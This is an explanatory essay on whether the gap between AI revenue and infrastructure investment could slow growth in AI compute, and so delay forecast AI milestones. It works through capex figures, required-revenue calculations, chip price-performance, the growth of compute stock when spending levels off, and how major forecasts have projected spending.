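# Does the AI Revenue Gap Limit Forecasts of Compute Growth?

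## The revenue gap and the argument that it will slow AI

The AI revenue gap is the difference between what AI products earn and what they would need to earn for investment in AI infrastructure to pay off. That investment is rising fast. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on chips, buildings and other long-lived assets, 84% more than a year before, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

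Many forecasts of AI progress assume that the computing power behind the best models will keep growing at roughly its recent pace, which requires more money each year. Some consultants, investors and researchers doubt that the money will keep coming. They argue that if AI revenue stays too low, computing power will grow more slowly and AI will reach milestones later.

### Compute and who pays for it

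Compute is computing power used for AI, which can be measured as a total number of operations or as a stock of chips. In training, developers adjust a model's internal parameters on huge amounts of data and practice problems until it performs well. A single training run for a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers also use compute for experiments, which are smaller trials that help them decide which designs and methods to use in a full-size run. Training and experiments together make up R&D compute. Inference compute runs finished models, either for users or for the developer's own work. Only inference for paying users earns money directly. Developers have to recover the cost of R&D compute later, through sales of the resulting model, so someone has to fund it in advance.

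Most of this compute sits in data centres, which companies build and equip through capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets, here mainly buildings, chips and servers. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, the biggest owners of cloud data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) cites a projection that their combined capex will exceed $700 billion in 2026, with about 75% going to AI infrastructure. Total capex therefore overstates their AI spending by about a third.

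People and businesses buy AI products, some of them from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers spend much of this revenue, and much of the money they get from investors, on renting compute from cloud companies. Cloud companies buy chips from designers such as Nvidia, which pay manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan to make them. Some companies do several of these things. Google, for example, trains models, owns data centres and designs its own chips.

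Suppliers near the far end of this chain can worry about demand even when their order books are full. *AI in 2026* (Cahn, 2025), an outlook from the venture capital firm Sequoia, described suppliers who feared that "the customer's customer" was less healthy than they would wish. Cahn put the end revenue from AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, against trillions of dollars of investment in data centres and energy over five years. That revenue has grown quickly since. TSMC's revenue had risen 50% since 2022 but its capex only 10%, and the company was making a point of talking to its customers' customers.

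The chain also makes AI revenue hard to add up. Developers spend part of their subscription revenue on cloud services, so a sum across companies counts some dollars twice. The owner of the data centre, who carries most of the capex, receives only a share of what the final customer pays. Hong (2026) reports in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* that the research firm Gartner estimates this share at no more than 30%.

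### Required revenue

Required revenue is the yearly revenue at which a given level of AI investment would earn a stated return. The revenue gap is required revenue minus actual or projected AI revenue. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), an assessment of whether AI is in a financial bubble, gives a simplified payback condition that shows what goes into the requirement:

AI revenue in a year ≥ capex ÷ L + operating costs + r × K

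Here L is the useful life of the equipment in years, K is the capital invested and r is the yearly cost of that capital, meaning the return that lenders and shareholders expect on it. Operating costs include power, cooling, labour and maintenance. The revenue required depends heavily on the useful life, so analysts who agree on spending can still disagree widely about it. A server that costs $60,000 has to earn $10,000 a year to cover its purchase price if it lasts six years, and $20,000 if newer chips make it obsolete in three.

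Gartner's version, from October 2026, sets the return at 12%. Hong reports that data-centre owners would need a cumulative $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030, and that Gartner expects at most $3.6 trillion of AI revenue to reach them, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion. Ending the calculation in 2030 makes it a strict test, because it seems to count the full cost of chips bought in 2029 and 2030 but not the revenue they would earn afterwards. Gartner expects the 12% return to arrive at the end of 2032 at the earliest, so its figures imply a late payback rather than none.

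### Bain's calculation of 2025

In September 2025 the consulting firm Bain & Company published a simpler calculation. Bain expected AI computing to need 200 gigawatts of electrical power worldwide by 2030, half of it in the United States, because demand for compute was growing more than twice as fast as Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Building enough data centres to meet that demand would take about $500 billion of capex a year.

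To turn the capex into required revenue, Bain's *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) uses the ratio of capex to revenue that cloud providers can sustain. Its figures imply a ratio of one to four. A company that can afford to put a quarter of its revenue into capex needs $2 trillion of revenue to support $500 billion:

$500 billion ÷ 0.25 = $2 trillion a year

Bain calculated that even if companies moved all their on-premises IT budgets to the cloud, and reinvested the roughly 20% it estimated AI would save on their sales, marketing, customer support and R&D budgets, the total would still fall $800 billion a year short of the revenue needed. These sources must therefore come to about $1.2 trillion a year.

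The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the ratio of capex to revenue. If cloud providers could sustain capex at a third of revenue, the same $500 billion would require $1.5 trillion and the shortfall would drop to $300 billion. At 40% it would almost vanish. Gartner's figures give some support to Bain's ratio of four dollars of revenue per dollar of capex. They put required revenue at $8.5 trillion against $7.5 trillion of capex from 2025 through 2030, little more than one dollar per dollar, but they count only revenue that reaches data-centre owners. If owners receive 30% of what customers pay, customers would have to pay about $28 trillion over the period. That is nearly four dollars per dollar of capex, though the agreement with Bain may be partly luck.

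Bain calculated the $800 billion shortfall by adding up the budgets and savings that customers could redirect to AI, about $1.2 trillion, and subtracting them from the $2 trillion in revenue needed. Actual AI sales could be well above or below $1.2 trillion. Bloomberg's *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says* (2025) nevertheless presented the shortfall as a forecast that AI companies' revenue would probably fall that far short. The $1.2 trillion may also cover only US companies, since the press release, *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025), refers to companies in the United States, while the $2 trillion is a worldwide requirement. If so, the $800 billion overstates the shortfall.

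A year later, Bain repeated the exercise and estimated that spending on AI infrastructure could reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031. At the same 25% ratio, the industry would need about $6 trillion of annual revenue. *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (Dina, 2026) reports that existing kinds of AI product could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion, which leaves a gap of about $4.2 trillion even at the top of that range. Unlike the earlier $800 billion estimate, this one subtracts projected AI revenue. The increase therefore reflects both higher projected infrastructure spending and a change in method, so it doesn't show that the gap grew fivefold in a year. Bain's own summary, *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026), concludes that AI has to open new sources of growth as well as raise productivity.

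Each of these figures is the revenue needed to earn a return on the investment. According to the 2025 press release, technology executives must find $2 trillion "to profitably meet demand". If the revenue does not come, whoever financed the data centres will earn less than they hoped, or lose money. The calculation does not show when they would stop spending, or whether they would stop at all. Three-quarters of the $700 billion that *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* cites for 2026 is $525 billion, so five companies alone are already spending more on AI than Bain's yearly figure for the whole world. AI revenue is nowhere near $2 trillion, so the funders have spent ahead of revenue, as builders of infrastructure usually must. It is unclear how long they will continue.

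### The argument in five premises

The argument that a revenue gap will delay AI milestones has five premises, which writers often don't separate.

1. **Revenue falls short of what the investment requires.** The calculations by Bain and Gartner support this premise, for the returns and ratios they assume.
2. **Revenue will not catch up in time.** A gap today proves little by itself. Cahn puts the building time of an average AI data centre at roughly two years, so spending comes well before earnings even when a project goes well. "In time" means before funders lose patience or the equipment loses its value.
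3. **Funders will then stop raising spending.** The funders include hyperscalers with cash of their own, lenders, and the investors who back AI developers. Spending need not fall for this premise to hold. If past growth in compute depended on budgets that rose every year, level budgets would be enough to slow it.
4. **The cut will reach frontier developers.** Data centres serve many customers besides the few companies that train leading models, and those companies also divide their compute between R&D and users. A cut could fall mostly on somebody else, or on uses that have little to do with training.
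5. **Slower compute growth will delay AI milestones.** A milestone here is a stated level of ability, for instance an AI system that can do the work of a human AI researcher. The size of any delay depends on how much progress comes from compute and how much from better algorithms.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together only about a 33% chance. Most of the premises can also be true to different degrees. For example, a small cut in spending that barely affects training would satisfy premises 3 to 5 as worded but change a forecast very little.

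Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make this argument in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. They note that many consumers distrust AI and many businesses struggle to adopt it, so the returns on investments of hundreds of billions of dollars are uncertain. If the investments do not generate revenue, they write, "companies may sharply reduce scaling investments". Training compute had been growing fivefold a year, and without continued investment that growth "would slow substantially". Gains in capability would then depend more on algorithms.

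In the passage, "if" leaves open whether revenue will fall short, and "may" leaves open how funders would respond. But the passage goes straight from companies' investment to training compute without addressing how a cut would be divided between training and everything else, so it assumes premise 4. It also calls the effect on capabilities a "potential ceiling" without estimating how long any delay would last.

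Bengio and colleagues also include scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Two of these involve weaker investment. In the scenario where progress stalls, a large drop in AI investment is one possible cause among several. In the scenario where progress slows, developers struggle to overcome their models' limitations, and investors see lower returns and hold back funding. The technical limitations cause much of that slowdown, and the loss of funding adds to it. The revenue-gap argument is a stronger claim, that a shortage of money could slow AI even while larger models keep getting better.

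*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that frontier compute will keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows quickly enough with scale to justify the cost. If it does not, the gap in compute between frontier models and models built on small budgets may shrink. Bain's 2025 article warns that, without innovations that bring in new revenue, progress could slow and leave AI development to those in markets with enough public funding. This warning allows for a funder who does not need a commercial return.

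### The case that spending will continue anyway

Critics of the argument can accept that revenue is too low, and even that it will stay too low for years, and still reject the conclusion. They deny premise 3, that funders will stop raising spending when returns disappoint. They think companies and governments have reasons to build that a payback calculation leaves out.

One reason is defensive. According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, cloud companies that do not invest may lose business customers and partnerships with model developers. Such a company compares a new data centre not only with a 12% return but also with what would happen if a rival had the capacity and it did not. A data centre that earns 4% falls short of the 12% return but may still be better than losing business to a rival. Bain describes the same dilemma for executives. If they build and demand slows, they could end up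 with "catastrophic" amounts of idle capacity, but if they hold back and demand keeps growing, they could lose market share.

The other reason is the strategic belief that whoever leads in AI will gain much more than the next few years' revenue. David Crawford, who chairs Bain's technology practice, described an "arms race dynamic between nations and leading providers" in the 2025 press release. Cahn, though doubtful about end revenue, wrote that Google and Meta were "fully betting the farm on AI" and that demand for capex from the large technology companies was stronger than ever.

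Defenders of premise 3 can reply that companies may want to spend more but lack the money. Defensive capex "can still destroy value", as *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* puts it, when the new capacity earns too little. According to *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, companies that fail to get more out of each dollar face a higher cost of capital at best, and at worst a shortage of capital that limits their growth. How soon that happens depends on who is paying. Gartner expects Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet to draw on cash from their other businesses, while the smaller, specialised cloud providers known as neoclouds must soon earn returns on their AI data centres to keep operating.

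## How spending turns into computing power

The compute that buyers add in a year depends on how much they spend and how much computing power each dollar buys. The second quantity is price-performance, which rises as chips improve. If spending grows by a factor s from one year to the next, and price-performance by a factor p, then:

growth of new compute = s × p

If spending rises 70% and chips become 30% more cost-effective, buyers add 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.21 times as much compute as they did the year before.

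A single developer's compute can grow faster or slower than the world's, because its share can change:

growth of one developer's compute = growth of the world's compute × growth of its share

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025. The world's compute roughly tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share must have grown by about a third. Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require capex to more than double every year. If price-performance improved by 30% a year, capex would have to roughly triple every year (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1).

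### Estimates of price-performance and growth

Chips differ greatly in computing power, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts chips to this unit by comparing their peak 8-bit operations per second. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of them were running, since buyers need a few months to install them.

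Epoch AI estimates price-performance by dividing the total peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Measured in constant 2025 dollars, price-performance has grown about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. In current dollars, which companies use to report capex, it has grown 45% a year.

Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Because the three years of data contain one big jump, the average depends a lot on where the period begins and ends. The worked examples below use 30% a year, Epoch AI's approximate figure for the longer history, which may be too cautious.

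The 49% figure also has weaknesses. It prices chips designed by Google and Amazon at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside buyer would pay, so those chips look like better value. It also relies on peak specifications, while real performance depends on memory, networking and software. For some work, the specifications understate the gains. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while peak computing power grew 2.6-fold.

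Hyperscalers have been raising capex by about 70% a year. Multiplied by the long-run 30% annual gain in price-performance, this gives 2.2-fold growth, well short of the tripling of the world's stock of computing power in 2025. Most of the difference comes from the switch to Blackwell. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, about three times the long-run gain. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $120 billion of spending on chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, a 63% rise that is close to the usual rate. Multiplying 1.63 by 1.91 gives 3.1-fold growth in the computing power bought.

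A smaller part of the difference comes from comparing purchases with the total stock of compute. Epoch AI estimates that buyers installed 2.7 times as much new compute in 2025 as in 2024, while the stock tripled. The stock's growth rate lags that of purchases, so the 2023 surge in sales still contributed to the stock's growth in 2025.

Hyperscaler capex is also only a proxy for the world's spending on AI chips, since it includes buildings and ordinary servers and leaves out other buyers. These differences do little to explain the shortfall, though. The five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so other buyers' compute grew more slowly than the hyperscalers' did.

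Growth now looks slower than in 2025. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the compute of the chips sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts growth at 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The newer figure matches the identity well, since 1.7 × 1.45 is about 2.5. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant. They may reflect a lull before Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July.

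### Why flat spending does not mean flat compute

Chips bought in one year keep working in the next. If buyers spend the same amount again, they add another year's purchases to what they already have, and those purchases are larger than the last because chips have improved. The stock grows each year by the factor:

1 + (this year's purchases ÷ last year's stock)

If spending has long grown 70% a year and price-performance 30%, the compute bought each year grows by a factor of 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.21. If the last boom year's purchases are 1 unit, buyers bought 1 ÷ 2.21 = 0.45 units the year before, 0.20 the year before that, and so on. With no chips retired, these purchases add up to a stock of about 1.83 units, so more than half of all compute is less than a year old.

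Now suppose spending stops growing. The same money buys 1.3 units the next year, and the stock rises from 1.83 to 3.13, or 1.71-fold. The year after, the same money buys 1.69 units and the stock grows 1.54-fold. The growth rate keeps falling as the stock gets larger relative to each year's purchases, but it never drops below 1.3-fold a year.

The table compares this with three other paths. In one, spending can grow only as fast as the cloud companies' operating cash flow, which is assumed to grow 23% a year. In another, buyers immediately halve their spending and keep it at that level.

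| Spending after the boom | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Long run | Stock after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 70% a year | 2.21× | 2.21× | 2.21× | 2.21× | 2.21× | 24 times the start |
| Grows 23% a year | 1.88× | 1.75× | 1.68× | 1.65× | 1.60× | 9.1 times |
| Stays flat | 1.71× | 1.54× | 1.46× | 1.41× | 1.30× | 5.4 times |
| Halves, then stays flat | 1.36× | 1.34× | 1.33× | 1.32× | 1.30× | 3.2 times |

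If spending stays flat, the stock of computing power still grows more than fivefold in four years, though it would grow that much in a little over two if the boom continued. If spending halves, the first year's purchases of computing power fall by only 35%, because chips have improved, and the stock still grows by 36%.

The results depend a lot on how fast price-performance improves. If it improves by 45% a year instead of 30%, four years of flat spending multiply the stock of computing power by 7.6, and the stock's growth settles at 1.45-fold a year.

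In practice the change would be less abrupt, because data centres already under construction and chips on order would keep adding compute for some time after budgets stopped rising.

### Slowdown, plateau and contraction

Forecasters sometimes say that compute growth would slow to the hardware-efficiency rate, where "efficiency" means computing power per dollar, not per watt. They mean that yearly spending on new compute is constant and the stock's growth has slowed to the factor p. In the flat-spending example, the hardware-efficiency rate is 30% a year, but the stock is still growing 41% a year after four years. A forecast that switches to the lower rate as soon as spending levels off will therefore understate compute.

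In a slowdown, the stock of compute grows by a smaller factor than before. In a plateau it stays the same size, and in a contraction it shrinks. All three weaker paths in the table are slowdowns.

If spending plateaus, total computing power keeps growing, but more slowly. For it to plateau too, buyers would have to buy only enough to replace the computing power they retire. With price-performance rising 30% a year, replacing the same fraction of the stock costs nearly a quarter less each year, so spending would have to keep falling. Computing power would shrink only if buyers retired more of it than they added, which depends on how long chips last.

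### Retirement

Cloud companies generally depreciate their chips (spread the cost in their accounts) over five or six years. According to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*, the investor Michael Burry argued that chips would be obsolete in two or three.

While purchases grow 2.21-fold a year, this disagreement over how long chips last hardly affects the stock. The chips retired each year equal about 2% of that year's purchases if chips last five years, and 9% if they last three. Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its totals for this reason.

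Retiring old hardware matters more once spending stops growing. If hardware lasts three years and spending is flat, the stock of computing power grows 1.66-fold in the first year and 1.45-fold in the second, then slows to its final rate of 1.3-fold in the third. Without retirement, growth would slow to the same rate, but much later.

If spending halves, the stock grows 1.27-fold in the first year and 1.19-fold in the second. It grows only 1.04-fold in the third, because the chips from the last and largest boom year all go out of service. Growth then recovers to 1.3-fold. A 60% cut would shrink the stock by 5 to 6% in the third year. So a deep cut in spending can produce a brief plateau or contraction, but only if chips have short lives.

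An old chip that still works stays in use only until power and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output, as Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains. The H100, one of the chips (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for AI, seems far from that point. It draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice that per chip once its other equipment is included. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 14 cents an hour. In late November 2026 an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Staff and space cost money too, but a collapse in rental prices could push these chips out of service more easily than a rise in power prices, which would have to be enormous.

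The cause of a spending slowdown therefore affects how many old chips stay in use. If suppliers can't make enough chips, rental prices stay high and owners keep old chips running. If customers don't want to pay for AI, rental prices fall and owners may retire old chips just as they buy fewer new ones. The revenue-gap argument concerns the second case, so assuming that no chips are retired probably overestimates computing power.

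### Rising prices

Higher hardware prices reduce p. In 2026, memory caused much of the price increase. It made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that contract prices for some kinds of memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs rose, and some cloud operators delayed or abandoned projects.

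*Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026) cites press reports of further price increases. Nvidia reportedly told large customers to expect servers shipping in early 2027 to cost 15 to 17% more. If price-performance would otherwise have improved by 30%, a 17% price increase would reduce that gain to 11% (1.3 ÷ 1.17). In the flat-spending example, the stock would then grow 1.61-fold in the first year instead of 1.71-fold. A single increase of this size cancels most of one year's improvement, after which price-performance can improve again from a lower level. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% covers only the period to 2025, so it doesn't reflect these increases.

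Power prices have less effect on new purchases. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spread over five years, the up-front cost is $7.6 billion a year. Doubling all running costs would therefore raise the annual total by only about a tenth.

### What renters pay

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so how much they get for their money depends on the rental price. A developer that triples its budget while rents rise 38% can rent only about 2.2 times as much. The extra rent goes to the owners of the chips and doesn't reduce the world's stock of compute.

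SemiAnalysis found that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Customers renewed H100 contracts, some of them through 2028, at the rates they had agreed two or three years before, even though most people in the industry had expected the arrival of Blackwell to make older chips much cheaper.

Later figures are higher still, although they come from different measures and don't form a single series. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rental transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That month, the cloud provider Nebius raised its prices for the second time in three months, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*.

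Newer chips have not made rented compute cheaper either, at least when measured by peak performance. The B300, a Blackwell chip, rented for $10.85 an hour in late November. Epoch AI counts it as about 2.5 H100s, so the price was about $4.30 per H100-equivalent, well above the $2.95 for an H100. Blackwell is much better value for those who buy the hardware. Renters may be paying extra because the new chips are scarce, or because they do some jobs better than their peak speed suggests.

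That scarcity may be easing. The B300's price fell 5.7% in the last week of November, while the H100's rose 2.1%. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks. If the excess lasts, developers will get more compute per dollar of rent, but data centre owners will earn less on what they have built and have less reason to build more.

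## What AI forecasts assume about future spending

Anyone who forecasts AI progress from compute has to project spending as well as chip prices. Forecasters have projected spending in four ways. Some extend a past trend until spending reaches a fixed share of GDP. Some extend the trend and ask whether AI could plausibly earn enough to support it. Some adopt AI developers' plans. Others use their own judgment about when spending growth will slow.

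AI forecasts also measure different things, so their dollar figures are hard to compare. A forecast may give the cost of one training run, the cost of building the cluster of chips it runs on, or the whole industry's capital spending. If a $10 billion cluster lasts five years, a training run that uses it for three months costs about $0.5 billion.

### Trends that stop at a share of GDP

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion in compute. After that, according to Epoch AI's summary, spending on the largest run would double every two years (41% annual growth), up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. At that pace, it would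 reach the limit in the early 2040s.

Cotra based the limit on past megaprojects. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts peak spending at 0.4% of US GDP for the Manhattan Project and about 0.8% for NASA during the Apollo programme. The NASA share would be $244 billion at today's GDP. Governments paid for both, and neither project had to earn a return. The limit is therefore a guess about how much a society would be willing to spend, and isn't based on an estimate of revenue.

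Epoch AI built a similar path into its Direct Approach model of 2023, which forecasts when developers will have enough compute for transformative AI. It starts from $61 million for the largest training run of 2023 and has spending grow by 146% to 246% a year (an 80% confidence interval). The limit is a share of gross world product, between 0.0137% and 1.46%. With world product at $117 trillion, that is anywhere from $16 billion to $1.7 trillion for a single run. Spending approaches the limit gradually:

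spending = L × (1 − e^(−T/L))

Here T is the spending that the trend alone would give, and L is the limit. When T equals L, spending is 63% of the limit.

The limit affects the forecast less than one would expect from its hundredfold range. At the middle of the growth range, spending roughly triples each year, so the trend reaches $16 billion in 2028 and $1.7 trillion in 2032. The model's median date for transformative AI is 2029, so much of the probability it assigns to transformative AI falls in years when the limit barely slows spending.

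The choice of spending trend matters more. Epoch AI first assumed that spending would grow 34% to 91% a year, based on the largest training runs. In October 2023 it switched to a trend based on all significant runs. Using the middle of each range, this change moves the forecast date of the first billion-dollar run from about 2029 to about 2026.

### How the capped trends have held up

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back from 2026, finds that Cotra came pretty close on willingness to spend and on the price of compute. Cotra's large error was to assume that algorithms would improve about 30% a year, when the actual figure was nearer 200%. So although the spending forecast was roughly correct, the median date came out around 2050, which now looks about twenty years too late.

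"Pretty close" describes the growth rate better than the level. Globaia's *Faster Than Oversight*, an online overview of AI trends, lists the cost of training one model as $388 million and the first billion-dollar run as still to come. If so, Cotra's figure of $1 billion for 2025 was more than double the actual cost. The Direct Approach range works out to $370 million to $730 million for 2025 and $0.9 billion to $2.5 billion for 2026, so $388 million is near the bottom of the 2025 range and far below the 2026 one. However, developers rarely publish what a run costs, and outsiders may not have estimated the cost of the largest runs.

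Total industry spending has grown faster than Cotra projected for a single training run. Hyperscaler capex is rising 70% a year, which doubles it about every 16 months. The five hyperscalers are putting roughly $525 billion into AI infrastructure in 2026, about 1.7% of US GDP and more than Cotra allowed for one run. The comparison is unfair because it sets a worldwide total against a single run, but it shows that companies can outspend the Apollo program without a government's budget.

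Forecasters who expected spending to grow slowly did much worse. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's numbers with those of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, who took part in a 2022 tournament. The superforecasters' median forecast was that the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, and that spending would then double every 8.4 years. The Direct Approach model's figure for 2023 was already higher, at $61 million. The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, but after Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

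### Trends checked against revenue

*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, extrapolates the growth of training clusters to predict one costing hundreds of billions of dollars around 2028 and one costing over $1 trillion around 2030. It also projects that the world's yearly investment in AI will rise from about $500 billion in 2026 to $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030.

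The essay supports these sums with an argument about revenue. Aschenbrenner thought a large technology company could reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about 2026. For example, Microsoft Office had around 350 million paying subscribers, and if a third of them paid $100 a month for AI features, that would bring in about $140 billion a year.

This shows that AI could earn a great deal, but not that it could earn enough to support the projected capex. At Bain's ratio of $4 of revenue for every $1 of capex, $100 billion of revenue supports $25 billion of capex. Capex of $500 billion would need $2 trillion of revenue, and the $8 trillion projected for 2030 would need $32 trillion, over a quarter of world GDP in 2023.

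So far, AI investment has grown despite the revenue gap. IndraStra's *Big Tech's AI Trillion-Dollar Bet* (2026) cites projections that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will invest around $650 billion in AI-related infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. Some of that pays for things other than AI, but the total is at least near the $500 billion Aschenbrenner forecast.

Single sites are further behind Aschenbrenner's forecasts of a 10-gigawatt cluster around 2028 and a 100-gigawatt one around 2030. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Meta plans 7.5 gigawatts for its Hyperion site in Louisiana and has ordered ten gas plants to power it. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, Hyperion would cost about $285 billion. But in 2025, Epoch AI expected the first 1.5 gigawatts or so to take until late 2029 or 2030. At the same price, $1 trillion would buy about 26 gigawatts,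 and the 100-gigawatt cluster would cost nearly $4 trillion.

Epoch AI made a similar check in *What Will AI Look Like in 2030?* (2025). Its earlier report, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), had concentrated on physical limits such as power, chips and data. The 2025 report extended the growth of training compute to 2030, which would take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and compared this with what developers would earn if their revenue also kept growing at its recent pace.

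Comparing two trends in this way is a useful test of consistency, but the trends aren't independent. Developers' revenue has grown partly because each generation of models used more compute than the last. If funders invested less, both trends would slow together and could still appear consistent.

### The plans of developers and suppliers

A forecaster can also start from what developers intend to spend. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's own compute projection to forecast time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. OpenAI's compute grows more slowly in this projection than it has in the past, so milestones come later than they would if past growth continued.

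Forecasters use a developer's spending plan because the developer knows its contracts, its suppliers and what its investors have promised. But the plan also depends on the revenue the developer hopes to earn, so a forecaster who uses its spending figures also assumes that revenue, often without realizing it. Developers also have a motive to show investors an ambitious plan, so if even the plan projects a slowdown, that is fairly strong evidence for one.

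The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, estimates how many chips manufacturers can make and assumes that somebody will buy them. It projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

Forecasting compute from chip supply has worked well so far. The forecast implies 18 to 19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counts about 20 million sold by then. While chips are scarce, supply determines how fast compute grows, so a forecaster can ignore demand. The method would fail without warning if buyers began to leave capacity unused.

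### A path that bends down by judgement

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier timelines model with the AI Futures Model, which takes yearly figures for the leading developer's compute and staff as inputs. These inputs grow more slowly in later years because the forecasters think growth may run into limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. The model has no formula linking investment to revenue. The forecast shifted by roughly five years, and the forecasters attribute about one of those years to slower growth in compute and staff.

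This is the only one of the four methods in which forecasters build in a slowdown before any fixed limit applies. A doubtful reader can enter a lower path and rerun the model, but can't tell how much of the existing slowdown reflects a shortage of money. Subtracting more for the revenue gap may therefore count part of that gap twice.

Halstead notes that the inputs behind this path date from December, and is now more optimistic about AI capex. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed much else about the model in August but left these inputs as they were. The three also made clear that their dates are conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. They had government intervention in mind, but a fall in investment isn't a technical obstacle either, so the condition, read literally, rules out the scenario in which funders lose patience. The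 inputs do, however, allow for some slowing of investment.

### Why investors may proceed in steps

The revenue-gap argument rests on the assumption that returns on AI investment will be disappointing. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that spending will slow even if returns are good, because investors have to wait to see whether they are.

The argument for expanding in steps is that nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and it would cost at least a thousand times as much. Investors can instead expand tenfold, release a product and look at the revenue before deciding on the next tenfold step. If the three steps cost 10, 100 and 1,000 units, an investor who stops after a disappointing first step has lost about 1% of the full cost. As an example of what happens when someone tries to skip the steps, Epoch AI cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who sought $7 trillion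 for AI infrastructure in early 2024. Investors and chip makers didn't believe it could be done.

Each step also takes longer than the one before. Lead time is the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. A developer that needs a few hundred chips can rent them within days, but at larger scales somebody has to build data centres, then power plants, then chip factories. Epoch AI estimates these delays:

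| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

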